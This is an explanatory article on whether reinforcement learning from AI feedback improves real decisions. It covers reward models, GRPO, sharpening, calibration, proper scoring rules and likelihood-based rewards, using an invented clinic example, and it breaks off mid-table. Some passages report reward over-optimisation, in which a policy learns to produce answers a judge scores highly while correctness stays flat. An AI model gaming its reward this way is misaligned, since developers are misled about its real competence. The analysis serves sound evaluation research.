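# How to tell whether reinforcement learning from AI feedback improves real decisions

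## How AI feedback trains a model, and what counts as a better decision

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on scores or preferences from an AI model. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to a prompt. A judge, usually a second model but sometimes the policy itself, scores the answers or picks the better of two. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The judge replaces the human raters used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method that became famous with ChatGPT.

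Much of the appeal of AI feedback is that it is cheap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) puts the cost of a single human preference at a dollar or more and one from a strong model at less than a cent. An AI judge can also score work that no program can check, such as a proof or a piece of advice. Large developers now rely on the method. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026), DeepSeek-V4's policy judges its own answers using a rubric (a written list of criteria), while Kimi K3 learns from a judge that ranks candidate answers in a tournament. The paper adds that neither developer reports whether answers that its judge scores at 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

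### From scored answers to a changed model

In the original form of the method, a separate reward model learns the judge's preferences and scores the policy's answers. The judge first compares two answers to each of many prompts. Developers then fit the reward model so that the gap between two answers' scores predicts which one the judge preferred. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer returns a single number. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the chance that answer A beats answer B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the reward and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only gaps matter. Adding 5 to every reward would change no prediction, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself.

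Next the policy writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the policy and π_ref is the model from which training started. The KL term measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's, and τ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. According to Liu and colleagues, the penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that drifts too far may exploit the reward model's weaknesses without improving.

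Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, also tested a version without a reward model. Their judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training. They average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, and rescale the result to between −1 and 1. They argue that a reward model becomes outdated because it learned from the starting model's answers, and the policy soon writes different ones. Having the judge score every answer directly avoids this, but the judge's errors then go straight into the reward.

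Many recent experiments update the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Suppose the policy writes four answers to one prompt and the judge scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.5. Each answer's "advantage" is its score minus that mean, divided by the standard deviation of the four scores (about 0.32), which gives +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The update raises the probability of the first two answers and lowers that of the last two, with the strongest effect on the answers that scored 0.9 and 0.1. A clipping rule limits how far one step can go. Groups are often larger than this, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question.

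This calculation doesn't take into account whether the answers are correct. If all four were wrong, the update would still push the policy towards the one that scored 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, which are larger at the extremes than in the example above, although the scores are nearly equal. (A common variant, which Agnihotri and Kapoor use, omits the division.) If all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal, a weakness that *RePO* (2025) notes for very easy or very hard questions. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore counts how often a judge gives the same reward to all the answers in a group of eight. An answer key produces such ties whenever every attempt fails. A judge with graded scores lets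 the policy keep learning from those prompts, but this helps only if the judge ranks better failed attempts above worse ones.

### Three signals that papers often run together

A model might advise a small clinic whether to treat a patient on the spot or refer the patient to hospital. For one patient, the training data record "refer". Developers could turn this case into a reward in three ways, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

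A reference-free judge reads the patient's notes and the model's advice, but not the recorded answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that such a judge can assess only whether an answer looks correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge is reference-free. It receives a problem and a response, and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. The term describes only what the judge receives during training, and a reference-free method can still depend on labels elsewhere, as when Agnihotri and Kapoor first adjusted their judge's probabilities on 1,024 labelled answers from other models.

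By contrast, a check against the reference answer compares the model's advice with the recorded "refer" and, in the simplest version, gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) writes this as R = 1{y ≡ y*}, where y is the model's final answer and y* is the reference. This works well for math problems with known answers, and in programming a test suite can do the same job. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls such rewards reliable and hard for the policy to manipulate directly, but notes that for many tasks an exact reference is missing or doesn't settle whether a response is correct. When correct answers vary in wording, a model can compare them with the reference. The reward model in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), for example, takes an expert-written reference as input along with the prompt and the response.

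That last arrangement is also AI feedback, and people loosely call both it and the reference-free kind an "LLM judge". The two fail differently, because a judge with a reference can misread whether an answer matches it, while a judge without one has to work out what is right. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) treats the presence of a reference as a separate variable, and studies reference-guided judging with 13 language models on five datasets before using it in training.

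The remaining signal is the probability that the policy itself gives to the reference answer. In *RLPR* (2025), the policy first writes its reasoning and an answer. The algorithm then replaces that answer with the reference and computes the probability that the policy gives to each token (word or part of a word) of the reference, given its reasoning. The mean of these probabilities is the reward. In the clinic's case, the reward rises when the policy's reasoning makes "refer" more probable. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this reward with versions that use the logarithm of the probability.

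Rewards of this type require a reference answer for every prompt, although *DARL* (2026) and other papers call them "verifier-free", which sounds like "reference-free". No judge evaluates the advice. A higher reward means that the policy assigns a higher probability to the answer recorded in the dataset, which may or may not be the best thing to do.

### What the founding papers measured

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the company Anthropic, established the method and introduced the phrase "RL from AI Feedback". The team first had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers using about ten written principles, then fine-tuned it on the rewrites. Next, a model chose the better of two answers under one of those principles. The team combined these choices with human labels for helpfulness to train a preference model, which supplied the reward. When asked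 which text they liked better, crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that had learned harmlessness from human labels.

Lee and colleagues directly compared human and AI feedback. Human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model to a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue. They preferred the human-feedback model to the same baseline 73% and 64% of the time, and these differences were too small to show which kind of feedback was better. For dialogue meant to be harmless, evaluators rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback model and 64% for the baseline. Both feedback-trained models tended to write longer answers, which may sway evaluators, but they still outperformed the baseline after a correction for length.

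This is good evidence that AI labels can replace human labels when the goal is to produce text that people approve of. But nobody acted on the summaries, so the win rates don't measure whether they would have helped readers make better decisions.

### A good decision can end badly

A decision is a choice of action, such as whether to treat a patient or refer them. The outcome is what happens afterwards, such as the patient recovering in three days or arriving at the hospital a week later with pneumonia. The reference label is the answer a dataset records as correct. It may come from an outcome, but often it is only what a doctor did, and the doctor may have been mistaken or over-cautious. Decision quality is the expected value of the chosen actions, given what the decision-maker could know at the time.

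In an invented example, treating a seriously ill patient on the spot causes a loss of 100, in a unit that combines harm and money. Treating a mildly ill patient on the spot causes no loss, and a referral causes a loss of 10 in either case. If the probability of serious illness given the notes is p, treating on the spot has an expected loss of 100p, so the clinic should refer when p is above 10%.

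At p = 5%, treating is the better decision, with an expected cost of 5 against 10, though one such patient in twenty will still be seriously ill. At p = 30%, treating is a bad decision, with an expected cost of 30 against 10, yet it ends well seven times in ten. Grading each case by its outcome would therefore count some good decisions as failures and most bad ones as successes. Averaging over many patients corrects this. At p = 5%, the clinic would need roughly 76 patients for the expected saving of 5 per patient to reach twice its standard error, and more if the saving were smaller.

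The same numbers show why a correct diagnosis differs from a good decision. For a patient at p = 20%, "mild" is the diagnosis most likely to be right, but the clinic should still refer the patient, so it needs to know the probability to decide well.

Confidence is the probability that a model gives to an answer. Researchers measure it from the model's token probabilities, from the share of repeated samples that agree, or from a figure written in the model's response, and these methods can give different results for the same question. Calibration is how closely such probabilities match actual outcomes. For example, about 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 should be right. If the model gives each patient in a group a 5% chance of serious illness but 20% of them turn out to be seriously ill, the clinic will treat people it should refer, with an average loss of 20 when 10 was possible.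 Calibration alone does not make a model useful, because a model that gives every patient the clinic's average rate of serious illness is well calibrated but does not help tell one patient from another.

Two more measures apply when a model's answers vary from one sample to the next. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is right, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If each independent sample has a 30% chance of being right, pass@1 is 30% and pass@4 is 76%. Pass@1 is closer to practice because the clinic's patient receives one decision. Pass@k helps in judging whether training has added anything new, because it indicates which right answers the model can produce at all.

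### Why the score went up

Suppose the clinic's developer trains the model on AI feedback and the average score rises from 0.70 to 0.80. The developer hopes the score rose because the model now makes better decisions, which would lower the average cost per patient if the clinic followed its advice. At least four other explanations are also consistent with the rise.

The model may have become more confident in answers it already favoured, which researchers call sharpening. In an early sign of this, *DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples but not pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Sharpening can help a user who sees only one sample, but it helps a clinic much less if the clinic already took the majority answer.

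The model may instead have learned to produce answers that the judge rates highly. Zhou describes training in which a judge accepted more and more answers while the share of correct ones stayed flat. Lambert treats such over-optimisation as a known risk of strong optimisers, since the reward is at best a proxy for the developer's goal.

If the score measures agreement with reference labels, a model can score higher by learning the errors in those labels. For example, if the clinic's doctors habitually referred patients they could have treated, a model that learns this habit will agree with the record more often without sparing any patient an unnecessary referral. Label errors can also hide a real improvement, because a model that departs from the habit for good reasons loses points.

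Finally, almost any training might have produced the rise, perhaps by teaching the model to finish within the length limit or to put its answer in the expected format. Agnihotri and Kapoor cite earlier work in which Qwen models, a widely used open family, improved even when the rewards were random, so they included a random-reward run in their own experiment.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A ten-point rise might come partly from sharpening, partly from flattering the judge, and partly from correctly sending a few more patients to hospital. The average score doesn't show how much each contributed.

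## Why a reward can rise while no decision changes

A simple calculation shows the effect of sharpening on its own. Suppose the clinic's model chooses between two treatments for each of 1,000 patients, and the reference label always records the right one. The treatment the model favoured before training is right for 800 patients. In every case, training raises the probability the model gives that treatment from 0.65 to 0.95.

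Before training, the mean probability of the reference label is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. The second term covers the 200 cases where the model gives the wrong treatment a probability of 0.65, which leaves 0.35 for the right one. After training, the mean is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77. A developer who rewards the probability of the reference label therefore sees a gain of 0.18. A developer who samples one answer per case and checks it against the reference label sees the same gain on average, because the chance of sampling the right answer is the probability the model gives it.

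The score from a reference-free judge would also rise, even if the policy had learned nothing about the judge's weaknesses. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, both before and after training, would accept 65% of the untrained model's sampled answers and 76% of the trained model's. But for each patient, the model still favours the treatment it favoured before training, so anyone who follows its favoured answer is still right 80% of the time.

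### How training sharpens a model

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, define sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards responses with a higher "self-reward", a measure of the model's own certainty. Their definition includes a model that judges its own answers. They point out that such training cannot give the model new information, but it can save computation. If a good answer takes many samples to find, training can make it likely on the first try.

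The mathematics follows from the training objective in the previous section, which weighs the reward against the distance from the starting model. The policy that maximises this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / τ).

If the reward is the logarithm of the starting model's own probability, this amounts to raising every probability to the power 1 + 1/τ and rescaling them to sum to one. In the clinic example, a power of about 4.76 turns 0.65 into 0.95.

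He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse a reward of 1 for the majority answer among the policy's own samples and 0 for any other. Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/τ). With τ = 1, three full updates would raise its probability from 0.65 to 0.83, then 0.93, then 0.97, although each step of real training makes only part of this change. The researchers prove that the probability approaches 1, whether or not the answer is correct, if the majority answer stays the same and every step makes it more probable.

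In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 math problems, using a reward for concentrated probability. On 22 problems, training only strengthened the model's initial answer, right or wrong. On the other three, its top answer went from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. When the team trained the model on six problems where the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, its answers to two unseen problems also went from wrong to right.

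Longer training did more damage than is possible in the clinic's example, where accuracy can't fall below its starting point because the favoured treatments never change. With majority votes as the reward on a large set of problems, accuracy at first matched or exceeded that of training on the answer key, then fell while the reward kept rising. Even the most stable settings that He and colleagues tested collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports less deterioration late in training when only selected responses are used in the update, so the timing and severity may depend on the method.

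Replacing the model's own votes with perfect labels doesn't remove the incentive to sharpen. Suppose the model can't learn anything from the notes that distinguishes the 200 patients it gets wrong from the other 800. If q is the probability it gives to its favoured treatment, the expected reward is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), or 0.2 + 0.6q. This is highest at q = 1, where the model is certain about every patient and wrong about one in five. Training on perfect labels could teach the model the right treatment for those 200 patients, but new patients benefit only if what it learns also applies to them.

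It is still unclear how much of the progress from reinforcement learning comes from sharpening. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sampled from an untrained model's "power distribution", which raises the probabilities of whole responses to a power, as above. With a single final response per question, this roughly matched a leading reinforcement-learning method and sometimes did better. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) then fine-tuned models to match the power distribution directly. The gains were noisy and appeared only for certain models and sampling tasks. They conclude that power sampling helps because it finds responses that already have high probability under the untrained model, and that matching the exact distribution matters little. Both papers suggest that the untrained model can already produce much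 of what training appears to add.

For models that reason at length, sharpening the probabilities of whole responses can change the favoured answer. If six lines of reasoning, each with probability 10%, lead to treatment A, and one with probability 40% leads to treatment B, a vote over many samples favours A by 60 to 40. Sharpening by squaring the seven probabilities and rescaling them gives B 73%. A developer who wants to know whether training changed any decisions has to compare final answers case by case, because the probability of the reasoning doesn't show whether they changed.

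### What misplaced confidence costs

The clinic can also refer a patient instead of choosing a treatment. Suppose a wrong treatment costs 10, a referral costs 1 and the right treatment costs nothing. As before, the clinic should take the option with the lowest expected cost, the general rule given in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). When abstaining is possible, this leads to Chow's 1970 rule, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes as abstaining when the expected cost of predicting exceeds the cost of abstaining.

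If p is the probability that the favoured treatment is right, treating costs 10(1 − p) on average, which is less than the cost of a referral only when p is above 0.9. The untrained model gives p as 0.65, so a clinic that follows this rule refers all 1,000 patients, at a total cost of 1,000. After training, the model gives 0.95, so the clinic treats everyone and harms 200 patients, at a total cost of 2,000. The model favours the same treatments as before, but the clinic now acts on them when it should refer the patients instead.

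A model that had really improved might be right for 920 patients and give its favoured treatment a probability of 0.92. The clinic would again treat everyone, but its 80 errors would cost 800. The mean probability of the reference label would rise from 0.59 to 0.85. Both kinds of training raise the reward, but sharpening doubles the clinic's cost, while the real improvement cuts it by a fifth.

The model with the larger rise in reward isn't always the better one. Suppose a model favours the same treatments as the untrained one, and so is still right for 800 patients, but has learned to tell clear cases from doubtful ones. In 500 clear cases it gives its favoured treatment a probability of 0.96 and is right in 480. In 500 doubtful cases it gives 0.64 and is right in 320. The clinic treats the clear cases, with 20 errors, and refers the rest, for a total cost of 200 + 500 = 700, the lowest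 so far. Yet the model's mean reward is only 0.73, compared with 0.77 for the sharpened model. A developer who chose between the two by reward would keep the sharpened model, which costs the clinic nearly three times as much.

### Scores that favour honest probabilities

A reward can rise while no decision changes if it rewards exaggeration. Suppose the reward is the probability the model gave to what proved true. A model with good reason to give its favoured treatment a probability of 0.80 would earn an expected reward of 0.68 by doing so, but 0.80 by claiming certainty. Strictly proper scoring rules remove this incentive. Gneiting and Raftery (2004) define them as rules under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the distribution from which the result is drawn. The Brier score and log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what proved true,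 are both strictly proper.

Another common design asks the model to write down its confidence but rewards it only for correctness. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, class this reward as only weakly proper, because an honest confidence figure scores the same as a false one. They also warn against using a proper score as the whole reward, because a model could then do well by giving an answer it expects to be wrong and stating very low confidence. Methods that train calibration therefore have to reward accuracy as well.

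The table compares the clinic's models and a "recalibrated" model that favours the same treatments as the untrained model and assigns each of them 0.80. Lower is better in the last four columns.

| Model | Probability given to favoured treatment | Favoured treatment right | Mean probability of reference label | ECE | Brier score | Log-loss | Cost of 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
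| Untrained | 0.65 | 80% | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.1825 | 0.55 | 1,000 |
| Sharpened | 0.95 | 80% | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.1825 | 0.64 | 2,000 |
| Recalibrated | 0.80 | 80% | 0.68 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| Sorts clear from doubtful | 0.96 or 0.64 | 80% | 0.73 | 0 | 0.1344 | 0.41 | 700 |
| More accurate | 0.92 | 92% | 0.85 | 0 | 0.0736 | 0.28 | 800 |

The untrained and sharpened models have the same Brier score because 0.65 and 0.95 are equally far from the true rate of 0.80. Log-loss, however, gets worse, from 0.55 to 0.64. A result from statistics explains how two proper scores can disagree. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, introduced a way of comparing forecasters that includes every proper scoring rule, and every simple choice between two actions, as special cases. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) puts the connection this way: every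 proper scoring rule is a mixture of cost-weighted errors, assuming that decision-makers set the best threshold for their costs. The scores differ in how much weight they give to each threshold. (Shuford and colleagues had studied the idea in 1966, according to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009).)

If a wrong treatment in the clinic example still costs 10 but a referral costs 3, the clinic should treat whenever the probability is above 0.7. With the untrained model it refers everyone, for a total cost of 3,000. With the sharpened model it treats everyone, for a total cost of 2,000. Sharpening saves 1,000 at this referral cost but loses 1,000 when a referral costs 1. Averaged over all referral costs from 0 to 10, weighted equally, the two models cost the same, about 1.91 per patient.

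The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) derives it by adding up a forecaster's losses over every threshold θ between 0 and 1. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of x incurs a loss of 2θ at each threshold below x, and these losses total x². If the event happens, the forecast incurs a loss of 2(1 − θ) at each threshold above x, and these losses total (1 − x)².

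*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) explains that log-loss weights each threshold θ in proportion to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so extreme thresholds count more. In the clinic's case, sharpening helps at thresholds between 0.65 and 0.80 and does harm between 0.80 and 0.95. Log-loss gives the harm more weight because that range is closer to 1.

A proper score that weights thresholds differently can reverse the ranking. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) discusses AI agents that overestimate their chance of success and so delay handing a task to a person. One of its scores puts most of the weight on low thresholds, and would rate the clinic's sharpened model above the untrained one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) observes that proper scores often rank forecasts differently, with no obvious reason to prefer one in general. But a clinic that knows its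 costs needs a score that gives weight to the thresholds it uses. In the table, the more accurate model has the best Brier score and log-loss, but at a referral cost of 1 the clinic would do better with the model that separates clear cases from doubtful ones.

### Net benefit at the clinic's own threshold

When the threshold is known, it is simpler to measure the decisions directly. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a method for doing so with medical prediction models. It calculates a net benefit at each threshold p_t:

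net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p_t / (1 − p_t).

In medical use, a true positive is usually a sick patient correctly flagged for an intervention, and a false positive is a patient flagged unnecessarily. For the clinic, true positives are right treatments and false positives are wrong ones. The odds at a threshold of 0.9 are 9, so each wrong treatment cancels nine right ones. The untrained model leads to no treatments, so its net benefit is 0. The net benefit is 0.80 − 0.20 × 9 = −1.00 for the sharpened model, 0.20 for the more accurate model, and 0.30 for the model that sorts clear cases from doubtful ones. In this example, these figures equal the saving per patient compared with referring everyone.

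People often find it hard to say how much worse one error is than another. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) shows how to work this out from a preference. A doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer has a threshold of 10%, which implies that missing a cancer is nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Since doctors' and patients' preferences differ, decision curve analysis plots net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds and compares the model with intervening for everyone and intervening for no one.

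The clinic's untrained and sharpened models each give a single probability for all patients, so at any threshold the clinic either treats everyone or refers everyone. Neither model can therefore beat the better of those two defaults. Sharpening only changes the threshold at which the clinic switches from one to the other.

Measures of ranking don't detect such a switch either. The usual one is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher risk than one without it. Vickers and colleagues note that dividing every predicted risk by 10 leaves the AUC unchanged, but a patient whose risk is 40% would hear 4% and decline a biopsy he needs. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* recounts a real comparison of two prostate cancer models, in which one ranked patients better, with an AUC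 of 0.67 against 0.61, but was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor couldn't decide which model to use from those two facts alone.

### Why calibration error cannot decide alone

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by their stated probability, then averages the gap between the stated probability and the share of correct answers in each bin. In the clinic's example, the true rate is 0.80 and training moves the stated probability from 0.65 to 0.95. The ECE is 0.15 both before and after training, even though the clinic's cost doubles.

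The ECE can also improve without any benefit to the clinic. Changing every 0.65 to 0.80 brings the ECE down to 0, yet the clinic still refers everyone and pays 1,000. For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but don't use it to choose between rewards. They use the Brier score and log-loss instead, because a model that always gives the base rate, like the one in the previous section, also has an ECE of 0. Three models in the table have an ECE of 0, and their costs range from 700 to 1,000.

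Because ECE is an average, it can also hide an error in the few cases that matter. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on 900 patients, all with probabilities well below 0.9, but gives 0.95 to 100 others and is right about only 75 of them. Its ECE is 0.02, which looks excellent. The clinic treats those 100 patients, for a total loss of 250, when referring them would have led to a loss of 100.

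### When higher confidence is a real gain

The untrained model in the example was under-confident: it gave 0.65 confidence to answers that were right 80% of the time. Raising its confidence to 0.80 could not have hurt the clinic at any referral cost, and would have saved money if the best threshold lay between 0.65 and 0.80. The further rise to 0.95 caused the harm. Whether a rise in confidence is an improvement therefore depends on where the model started.

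The effect of sharpening on calibration depends on how confident the model already is. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured how well models' probabilities over the meanings of their answers matched their accuracy. Nearly all the base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, were well calibrated when they answered immediately. On math problems, they became systematically under-confident when they reasoned before answering, so some sharpening could correct them. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models directly for their confidence and found instruction-tuned models significantly worse calibrated than base models. Sharpening would worsen the calibration of a model that is already over-confident.

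Sharpening can greatly reduce costs for a user who can draw only one sample. If the clinic treated every patient according to a single sampled answer and ignored the probabilities, sharpening would lower its cost from 4,100 to 2,300 by raising accuracy per sample from 59% to 77%. Referring everyone would still be cheaper.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives an idea of how large this effect is in a real model. Using sixteen candidates per question improved the untrained model's results by 12.4 points. Training the model towards the same sharpened distribution achieved 11.6 of those points with a single response, so users got most of the benefit with far less computation. Using sixteen candidates with the trained model added another 1.6 points, for a total of 13.2. Someone who already used sixteen candidates would therefore have gained only 0.8 points from the training.

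## Experiments that reward the probability of the reference answer

Since 2025, several research groups have trained models with a reward based on the probability the model gives the reference answer. The best-known methods are VeriFree, RLPR, JEPO and NOVER. In the clinic's case, they would reward the model for the probability it gives the recorded answer, "refer". Sharpening can raise that probability without changing any decision.

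### From a probability to a reward

For a prompt x and the policy's reasoning z, let π(y* | x, z) be the probability that the policy gives to the reference answer y*. The methods turn this into a reward in different ways:

- VeriFree uses the probability of the whole answer, π(y* | x, z).
- RLPR uses the mean probability of the answer's n tokens, (1/n) Σ π(y*_t | x, z, y*_<t), where y*_<t stands for the tokens before the t-th.
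- A log-probability reward uses log π(y* | x, z).
- JEPO scores a group of G reasoning traces together, as log[(1/G) Σ π(y* | x, z_i)].

(NOVER, a close relative, builds its reward from perplexity, a measure explained below.)

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* introduces VeriFree, which uses the probability the policy gives the reference answer as the reward. Suppose the record says "refer" and, after some reasoning about the patient, the policy gives that answer a probability of 0.3. If a developer sampled the final answer many times and gave a reward of 1 for each match with the record, the average reward would be 0.3. VeriFree gives a reward of 0.3 directly. Its expected reward is therefore the same as in training on the answer key with exact matching, but without the noise from sampling the final answer. It also keeps the answer key's weaknesses, including the incentive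 to sharpen.

Rewarding the probability of the reference answer works poorly when the answer is long, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the reference has 200 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 0.90, the product is about 7 in 10 billion. Better reasoning that raises each token's probability to 0.92 makes the answer about 80 times more probable, but the reward is still only about 6 in 100 million, so the policy learns almost nothing from the difference. If the reward is the log probability instead, it rises from −21.1 to −16.7, a large enough difference for the policy to learn from.

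*RLPR* gives another reason for averaging token probabilities, which is that their product is too sensitive to a single word. If the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but raises the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. The first probability may be low merely because the model preferred a synonym.

JEPO averages the probabilities that a group of traces gives the reference answer and then takes the logarithm, instead of averaging the logarithms. If one trace gives the reference a probability of 0.9 and another 0.001, the average of the two logarithms is −3.5, while the logarithm of the average probability is −0.8. One good trace can therefore keep the group's score high even when the others are poor.

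The logarithm also changes what the model gains from exaggerating its confidence. Cutting the probability of the right answer from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers VeriFree's reward by less than 0.01 but lowers the log-probability reward by 4.6. Unlike VeriFree's plain probability, the log-probability reward is strictly proper, because it is log-loss with the sign reversed. VeriFree should therefore produce more concentrated answers than the log-probability reward, and experiments have found that it does.

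### Questions with short answers

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, published in February 2026, Kwiatkowski and colleagues at Meta's FAIR laboratory compared all these rewards except NOVER's. They trained two instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, on two sets of math problems with short answers, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). They also trained the models with ordinary reinforcement learning on the answer key, and with supervised fine-tuning, which taught them to write the reference answer immediately after the question, without reasoning.

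Each cell below gives the percentage of problems solved when the model always takes its most likely next token, the percentage solved when it samples, and the perplexity of the reference answer. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so a perplexity of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Lower perplexity is better. The trained models wrote 32 reasoning traces per problem during reinforcement learning.

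| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 / 10.8 / 67.3 | 21.2 / 16.6 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 5.2 / 137.3 | 14.0 / 11.0 / 13.1 |
| Answer key | 42.7 / 41.4 / 13.9 | 55.9 / 55.4 / 8.3 | 28.6 / 28.5 / 16.9 | 38.3 / 38.6 / 34.9 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2 / 41.4 / 7.1 | 56.5 / 53.3 / 5.9 | 31.8 / 28.5 / 10.3 | 38.7 / 36.8 / 15.3 |
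| Mean token probability (as in RLPR) | 44.0 / 38.4 / 3.0 | 57.4 / 47.3 / 2.0 | 30.8 / 21.7 / 3.7 | 39.2 / 28.8 / 2.3 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 / 34.7 / 2.2 | 56.8 / 44.2 / 1.6 | 32.4 / 18.0 / 2.3 | 37.9 / 25.8 / 1.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4 / 10.0 / 2.6 | 18.3 / 12.0 / 2.0 | 9.9 / 5.1 / 2.7 | 11.5 / 6.5 / 2.1 |

When the models always chose the most likely next token, those trained with any form of reinforcement learning solved far more problems than the untrained model, and scores under the different rewards were within four points of one another in each column. Some of the initial gain may come from learning the format, because the team counted an answer only if it matched the reference exactly inside the required tags. JEPO, which the team ran only with groups of four traces, did about as well as the plain log-probability reward.

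On MATH, Llama trained with the VeriFree reward beats Llama trained with the log-probability reward by 6.7 points when the models sample, but by only 0.9 when they take their most likely tokens. Most of the lead under sampling therefore comes from the VeriFree model putting more probability on its most likely tokens. A developer who compared only sampled answers would credit VeriFree with an improvement that a user could get from the other model by turning sampling off.

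The ranking reverses when the methods are compared by perplexity. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that models trained on log-probability leave some probability on every plausible answer, so they are less often confidently wrong. Training on the answer key had the opposite effect, most clearly with Qwen on DeepScaleR, where the success rate rose from 14% to 38% while perplexity rose from 13 to 35. The model solved many more problems but gave the right answer far less probability on others. That could matter a great deal to a clinic that refers its doubtful cases, although perplexity alone doesn't show how well the model would separate those cases from the rest.

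*RLPR* offers evidence from a wider range of subjects. Its team trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 prompts, none of them mathematical, and tested it on seven benchmarks in science, general knowledge and math. These benchmarks grade the final answers, so raising the probability of the reference answer improves scores only if the model's answers change. Average accuracy rose from 40.9% to 53.6%, slightly above the 52.6% from training with rule-based answer checks. VeriFree reached 49.4% when the team reran it on the same base model. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models gained 6.7 and 6.1 points.

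These gains in accuracy are real, but the low starting point makes them look larger. Qwen's instruction-tuned version of the same model already scores 49.0%, so ordinary post-training produces a gain about two-thirds as large. The RLPR team also sampled its answers, so concentration may have contributed to the gains.

### Long answers, and what a better perplexity proves

Advocates of these rewards mainly want to use them where no checker exists. Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on two datasets of about 50,000 long answers each. Alpaca contains general instructions with written responses, and NuminaProof contains mathematical proofs. The researchers measured success by the perplexity of the reference answer.

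| Model and dataset | Perplexity, untrained | Perplexity, VeriFree reward | Perplexity, log-probability reward | Perplexity, supervised fine-tuning | Reasoning tokens, untrained | Reasoning tokens, log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 474 | 9 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 226 | 5 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 134 | 14 |
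| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 84 | 17 |

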